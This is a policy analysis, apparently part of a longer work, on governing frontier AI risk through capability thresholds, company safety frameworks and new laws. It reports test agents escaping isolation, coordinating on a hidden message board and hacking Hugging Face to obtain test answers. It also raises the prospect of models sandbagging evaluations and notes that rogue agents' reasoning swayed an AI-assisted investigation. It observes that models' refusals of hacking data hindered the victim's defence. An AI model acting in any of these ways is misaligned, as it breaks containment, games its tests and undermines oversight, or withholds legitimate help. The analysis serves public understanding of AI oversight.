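European policy has meanwhile moved towards faster innovation. In October 2013 the European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank, proposed an "innovation principle". Leonard (2016) explains in *The Innovation Principle* that lawmakers would have to assess and address how any proposed legislation would affect innovation. The chief executives of 12 companies, including the chemicals firm BASF, backed the idea. A World Economic Forum article making their case used the European Commission's reluctance to decide on GM crops as its main example of the problem.

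Corporate Europe Observatory's *innovation principle trap* (2018) attacked the principle as a lobbying tool. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, warned that because nobody had defined "innovation", companies could weaken almost any rule by claiming it harmed innovation. When some members of the European Parliament tried to remove the principle from the EU's next research programme that December, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2018) urged other members to keep it.

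The European Commission adopted a milder version than either side's rhetoric suggests. In *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, it says officials should consider innovation while upholding Europe's standards. They can set a result and let companies choose how to achieve it, or create "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

Officials don't have to follow this guidance, and many don't. Renda, Dell’Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, examined 219 of the Commission's impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 40, or 18%, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. The Commission's scrutiny board had reported 35% for 2017 and 2018. Different people produced the two figures, so differences in method may explain part of the fall. Renda and colleagues also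 repeat an earlier finding that the innovation principle lacks a clear legal basis and a widely accepted definition, and that officials don't know enough about it. Critics make similar complaints about responsible innovation.

The principle has had more success as a political priority. Rodríguez and Urueña trace this through the EU's strategy documents, especially the 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi blamed strict, precautionary regulation for holding back European companies. Rodríguez and Urueña read his report as implying that missing the opportunity is the truly irresponsible choice. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a European Innovation Act. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes new European Innovation Act* (2026) describes measures to help young companies raise money against their patents and make it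 easier for public bodies to buy research together, as well as a separate proposal on sandboxes.

Rodríguez and Urueña conclude that risk-based governance now has two sets of critics with opposite complaints. Advocates of faster innovation think regulators are too strict about harm, while advocates of democratic control think regulators consider little except harm and leave purposes and promised benefits unexamined. The second group therefore suspects that risk rules protect innovators, because a company whose product passes the safety test can claim to have behaved responsibly.

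That suspicion applies to the wristband, which a safety regulator would approve without asking why anyone wanted it, but not to the vaccine laboratory. The laboratory's purpose would be publicly acceptable however closely it was examined, and its main obstacle is a numerical limit. If the limit were relaxed to speed up research, public debate about the laboratory's aims would not replace it.

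## How do AI capability thresholds work?

The analysts in the vaccine example could estimate the chance of an escape and compare it with a limit. Frontier AI developers can seldom do this, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and a model's effects depend on what its users do with it. They have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Developers write and publish their own frontier safety frameworks, which set out what will happen at each threshold.

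### From a harm to a safeguard

A developer designing a threshold starts from a disaster and works backwards. With biological weapons, for example, it would go through five steps:

1. It chooses a severe harm, such as an attack that kills thousands of people.
2. It works out how a model could contribute. Someone with a science degree might fail to make a weapon today because experiments go wrong in ways that textbooks don't explain. A model that could diagnose the failures might get them past that obstacle.
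3. It names the capability that would matter. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
4. It tests the model. Testers might give it laboratory problems, or compare how novices manage with and without its help.
5. If the model has the capability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer applies the safeguards it has specified, either before releasing the model or before developing it further.

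Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, can still sell a model that crosses this threshold because it uses several safeguards. Classifiers screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into answering anyway, and it guards the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without the screening.

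The fourth step causes the most trouble, because it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly. Anthropic (2026), in a log of changes to its policy, admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

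Models also improve between tests, so a developer needs some warning before one reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. The company found that it could not predict this with confidence and dropped the figure in 2024. By February 2026 it was reporting that it could no longer easily rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked.

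### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, including capability thresholds. The simplest kind is a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this number before training, but it is a poor guide to danger because one company may build a more capable model than another with the same computing power. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

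Capabilities are a better guide to harm, but an imperfect one, because how much damage a model's hacking skill could do also depends on who can use the model and how well their targets defend themselves. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever capability produces it. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues suggest an AI version that would cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

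They consider risk thresholds more principled. A company that has written down how much risk it will accept can't easily decide to accept a bit more once a profitable model is ready. It can also compare different kinds of danger and spend its safety budget where it will do the most good. And it doesn't have to commit to particular safety measures too early, because it can choose any that bring the risk below the limit.

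But somebody has to estimate the risk, and for AI this is extremely hard. A general-purpose model has a great many uses, good and bad. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Setting the limit means deciding how to weigh benefits against harms and how much to give up for safety.

The last objection also applies to capability thresholds, though less obviously. A developer that releases a model just below its biological threshold has accepted some added chance of an attack without saying how much. The objection about low estimates is stronger, because an outsider with access to the model can rerun a capability test but would find it much harder to check a guess about how many terrorists there are.

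Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Risk estimates could also inform those decisions directly, but only as one consideration among several until they become more reliable. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in this indirect way, to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits for AI.

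### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. (The limit and all the figures below are invented.) Analysts think that five groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has to get through three stages:

| Stage | Chance of success without AI |
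|---|---|
| Obtain the starting material | 1 in 50 |
| Complete the laboratory work | 1 in 100 |
| Release the weapon without being caught | 1 in 10 |

Without AI, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 5 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The government is therefore willing to let a model double that chance.

If the model helps only with the laboratory work and raises the chance of completing it to x, the added risk is:

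5 × 0.02 × 0.1 × (x − 0.01) = 0.01 × (x − 0.01)

This stays within the limit as long as x is at most 0.02, so the model may raise a group's chance of completing the laboratory work from 1% to at most 2%.

The developer now has a limit on what the model can help people do, but it can't easily test whether the model stays within that limit. To reliably tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one, it would need a trial with about 2,300 novices working with the model and another 2,300 without. So it asks experts for a substitute test. They judge that x will stay below 2% if the model solves fewer than 60% of a set of real laboratory problems. To leave a margin, the developer sets its capability threshold at 50%.

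The next model solves 70%, and the experts now put x at 6%. The added risk would be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, five times the limit. The developer can still release the model if its classifiers stop at least 80% of the groups that seek this help.

Those answers depend heavily on the number of groups. If there were 50 a year instead of five, the model could raise the chance of completing the laboratory work only to 1.1%, and the classifiers would have to stop 98% of the groups. An engineer running the test would see only a score of 70%, with no sign that the limit for an acceptable score depended on a guess about terrorism.

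### Three companies' frameworks

Developers don't usually publish a calculation like this one. Anthropic has used version 3.4 of its policy since 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels of danger. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
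| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control |
| Levels | Two thresholds for weapons (known and novel) and one for each of the others | High and Critical in each area | One or two "critical capability levels" in each area |
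| Consequences | Safeguards the company plans for itself, with stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A review of the safety case before release and, for automated AI research, before large-scale internal use |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

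A model at OpenAI's High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at its Critical level could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It gives no probability for either level.

The companies also disagree about which harms need a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, so a model's hacking ability could put it at OpenAI's highest level without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic does deal with some other dangers through separate policies. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulating people.

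The required safeguards have become less specific over time. Anthropic used to list particular controls for each "AI Safety Level". It found the lists too rigid, and for future models it now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This lets a developer use better methods as they appear, but Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about version 2 of that framework. It calls the structure more sensible than before, but says the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

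At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the final decision, and members of the public have no vote. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" approve its risk assessments, and OpenAI's leadership takes advice from an internal safety group.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a firmer consequence. According to GovAI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge was still in place in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

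Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

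The difference between Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own promises is clearest for novel biological weapons, meaning those that only a few hundred leading specialists could now develop. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure models against well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean resisting most operations by the best state hackers. It promises to extend its own existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting such threats.

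Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

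Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race among companies with uneven safeguards. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

The change angered critics. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. But every company in a race can make the same argument, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A promise to stop was useful mainly because competitors and governments could hold Anthropic to it, and Anthropic gave up that accountability before that situation arose.

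### Has Anthropic reached its research threshold?

The threshold for automating AI research matters because a model that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

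"Twice" here means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose developers normally triple their computing power and make their methods three times as efficient each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of that would give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough to reach that rate.

Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the definition refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

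In November METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested the definition with access to confidential data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two falls well inside that range, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

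Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amendment to Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold's definition allows Anthropic to act on an expected rate of progress.

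Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to keep comprehensive logs of important AI development work, have AI systems search them for security threats, and research stronger defences against the best-resourced attackers. If the public version of a risk report on a highly capable model omits important passages, an outside expert must also review the full text. Anthropic's policy did not require a wait before new models help build their successors, but the company added one of 14 days at the end of November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

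### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking abilities at Critical, its highest level, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

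Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. It had already paused some training, including work on Astra, while it improved its controls. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring of its tool use among the new restrictions. The monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

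OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. It had trained the public version to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and it limited access to the most powerful cyber tools. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these restrictions would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

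The threshold clearly had an effect, since OpenAI accepted extra costs and withheld abilities that customers would have paid for. But the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI a separate reason to tighten its controls, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI also wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

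Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a system in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. The reviews depend partly on how a model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, as well as on what it can do.

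OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed limits for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each limit, and that the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity, like compute, is easy to measure, but neither shows what a model could do to a hospital's computers.

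### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly borrowed the companies' method. GovAI says the frameworks provided a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must state its "risk acceptance criteria" in advance. For the main dangers, it must define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, though it may add other measures, including estimates of risk. The company chooses where to set the tiers, but must explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a margin for error and not go ahead if the risk is too high. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break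 the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. HSE's test for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a maximum frequency, whereas SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material" risk without specifying a probability.

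New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar as amended to California's law, but will give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also draws on developers' frameworks.

These laws let a state enforce promises that were once voluntary. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The laws also give companies a reason to promise less in the document a state can enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents for legal purposes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has called Anthropic's document a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally.

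OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal document, is broader than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in at least one respect. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. Both are on the EU Code's list of dangers, so the law seems to have widened the set of harms for which OpenAI defines levels.

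Congress could still replace the state laws. The same post by thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of those laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broad federal pre-emption.

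## Do capability thresholds meet the standards of risk governance?

California can fine a developer for breaking its own frontier safety framework, so it matters how much the developer has promised in it. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best framework earned only about a third of the available marks.

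### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Six others had made the same promise but had not published one. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they weighted by importance and sorted into four groups that counted equally. A company scored lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will.

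Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| What the criteria cover | Median | Best single company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% | 39% |
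| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 49% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues think these gaps may have different causes. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company could copy them, and a few have. Methods for analysing the risk from a frontier model are much less developed, so companies have less to copy.

No company stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. xAI sets its limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage but, like OpenAI, gives no probability. HSE's test for major industrial sites would be useless without a probability. Every large chemical works would fail a rule that no accident may kill 50 people, because none can reduce the chance to zero.

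The companies also set no measurable limits for their safeguards, such as the largest share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in the outside world. In the invented example of a limit on biological attacks, the help a model could acceptably give depended on how many groups were attempting one. A developer that monitored only its model's test scores would not notice if more groups began trying.

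Nine companies scored zero on finding unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. They mostly test for dangers already on their lists. Methods exist for looking more widely, such as asking testers to search for harmful behaviour without telling them what to look for. OpenAI's first framework included a team for identifying new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

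### How far can the scores be trusted?

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised to share. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present but did not assess its quality, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still score well for having one.

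SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the paper from which the team took its criteria. Other scorers have reached different rankings. For example, AI Lab Watch, which considers companies' wider behaviour, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The ranking is therefore fragile, but the finding that nobody has stated a full risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the twelve documents.

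Several of those documents have since changed. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so its 34% score includes credit for a promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. OpenAI has also been replacing the system they scored.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give some of them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's definition of one research threshold had included a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is less precise. Neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders could not tell whether it had a good reason, such as learning that a threshold was badly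 chosen, or had only given itself more freedom.

### What kinds of incertitude does AI involve?

Companies could supply some of the missing numbers now. For instance, if a developer tested its safeguards against 300 independent jailbreak attempts and none succeeded, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind would succeed. This is risk in Stirling's strict sense, though only until attackers invent a new kind of attempt.

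Drawing on an international safety report, Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are. These harms are already happening, so they should be the easiest to count. Xavier also describes OECD scenarios for AI up to 2030, which range from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD assigns them no probabilities and thinks the evidence can't rule any of them out. A company planning its safeguards for 2029 therefore faces uncertainty in Stirling's sense.

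The danger that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons is also mainly a case of uncertainty. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of this danger in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous questions.

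Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the trial could not detect a modest effect on the whole sequence. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI help also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. Still, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

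The invented biological limit allows a model to at most double a group's chance of completing the laboratory work. In the largest public trial of its kind, Hong and colleagues' interval for the three core tasks together runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Because that interval includes effects above and below the limit, the trial could not show whether these models were acceptable.

The result counts against relying on written tests. AI models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet in the laboratory they often gave novices incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A company that relied only on benchmark scores could have overestimated the danger in 2025. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since, so no one can rely on its result to judge current models. A new trial would also be out of date by the time it was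 published, since this one took eight weeks to run and another six months to appear.

### Which harms, and compared with what?

People also disagree about which harms should have a threshold, a disagreement Stirling would call ambiguity. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) first drafted *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* to cover the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with people from industry, universities, government and civil society, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They argue that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from harms that current models already cause.

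Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects a million applicants from one ethnic group. Nobody dies, and no laboratory test of the model's abilities would detect the problem. A better test would not settle the dispute, which is over whether the framework should cover this kind of harm.

Companies seldom explain why they leave a danger out. Stelling and colleagues found that only three companies scored above 10% for giving such reasons. Cohere did explain why it excluded AI systems that copy themselves, saying that research on the danger was still immature. But immature research can't show that the danger is small.

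Another dispute is over what to compare a new technology with. In the British farm-scale trials, scientists argued over which conventional crop to compare with the GM one. AI companies have to decide whether to compare a new model with a world without AI or with models people can already use. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. Over several releases, however, it can hide a large increase in risk. If five models in a row each raise the chance of an attack by 20% over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the chance ends up about two and a half times its starting level.

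### What did OpenAI fail to foresee?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what ignorance can look like in practice, although OpenAI had foreseen some of it. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each one. OpenAI ran them in an isolated environment with no internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely in search of answers to the test.

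OpenAI had isolated the test because it expected hacking ability to be dangerous, and cyberattacks were one of the categories in its framework. Cheating was also foreseeable, because researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to earn a reward.

OpenAI had not expected the agents to cooperate. It had given them separate tasks and no means of communicating, but they set up a message board, shared discoveries, divided the work and took on each other's goals. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that they began "unexpectedly communicating". The agents could do far more together than any one could alone, so testing one agent's ability would have underestimated the danger.

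Under a system of capability thresholds, a developer tests a model to find out which safeguards it needs, but here the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so a safety review before public release would not have caught the problem.

But OpenAI had some warning. An agent left the first message in mid-May, and in late May an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, staff dealing with an outage rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board. The leaders of that work didn't understand what the board was, and the agents soon made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

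The petroleum industry often counts a risk as "unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it, according to Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. By July, cooperation between agents was that kind of unknown at OpenAI. The company could have dealt with it by getting the May observations to the people responsible for security, which is much easier than predicting something nobody has imagined.

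OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said that his firm's agents had already produced similar results (Geo News, *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026). This fits Stirling's view that ignorance describes the state of knowledge of a particular person or institution.

Stirling recommends monitoring as a defence against ignorance because it can reveal problems that nobody predicted. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and it believes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. But the investigation of the attack by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, gives reasons for caution. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' behaviour. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief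 scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying that this analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks when the first warnings appeared.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

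Collman, Rogero and Brewer were writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, though they were giving their own views. They argue that a responsible developer would estimate four things:

- the chance that it has failed to think of a dangerous capability;
- the chance that its tests miss a capability the model has;
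- the chance that its safeguards are inadequate;
- the risk that remains after all this.

None of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues examined included a way to produce these estimates. To show how much doubt the companies had left out, the researchers added it to the companies' wording. For instance, Google DeepMind described what it would do about models "reaching" a critical level, and the researchers changed this to models "assessed as" reaching it. The difference matters because tests can miss an ability, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on them.

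Small doubts about each step of a framework also add up to a larger doubt about the whole. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it has listed every serious danger, 90% sure that its tests would detect each one, and 90% sure that its safeguards would work. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. Readers can't see this combined uncertainty if the framework describes each step without giving its chance of failure.

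Collman and colleagues examined versions from December 2023 to March 2025, several of which the companies have since replaced. They also start from the belief that catastrophe is very likely, which many AI researchers reject. But their criticism doesn't depend on that belief, because a reader who thinks the danger is small could equally ask a company to write down its estimate of the risk.

Critics of capability thresholds want companies to publish a risk estimate even if it is a guess. Defenders reply that a guess could do more harm than good. If a company announced that its model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, officials might give the figure the same weight as an accident rate based on decades of records. Koessler and colleagues at GovAI preferred to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because such estimates are unreliable. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for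 rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

This is a good argument against publishing a single invented figure, but a weaker one against publishing a range. If analysts could say only that between five and 50 groups a year attempt a biological attack, the developer in the invented example could design its classifiers to stop 98% of them, which would be enough whether there were five groups or 50. Publishing the range would also let outsiders see which assumption mattered most. Raman and colleagues themselves recommend comparing likelihood with severity and leaving a wide margin of safety for what nobody can estimate.

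The shortage of reliable probabilities also does not excuse the low scores for governance. A company can appoint an internal auditor without estimating the chance of a pandemic, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can also look for new kinds of danger without knowing how likely they are.

According to Stelling and colleagues, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum notes that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several companies have therefore judged their own risk partly by what others do. But if every company does this, one that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. An agreement between companies, or a law that applied to all of them, would address this problem better.

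### Separate plans for a shared emergency

Each framework covers what one company will do, but an accident may involve many organisations. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies have concentrated on preventing disasters and neglected how they would respond together if prevention failed. The companies' triggers are internal and deal with one hazard at a time. It is unclear, for example, who would do what if a model copied itself out of a company's control but then failed to improve itself.

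Other fields have prepared for such moments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of power grids and other essential services.

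The response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that AI lacks such arrangements. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. According to Geo News, Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American models would not process the data. Their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Each American company may have had sensible reasons for blocking requests about hacking, but together their restrictions hindered the victim.

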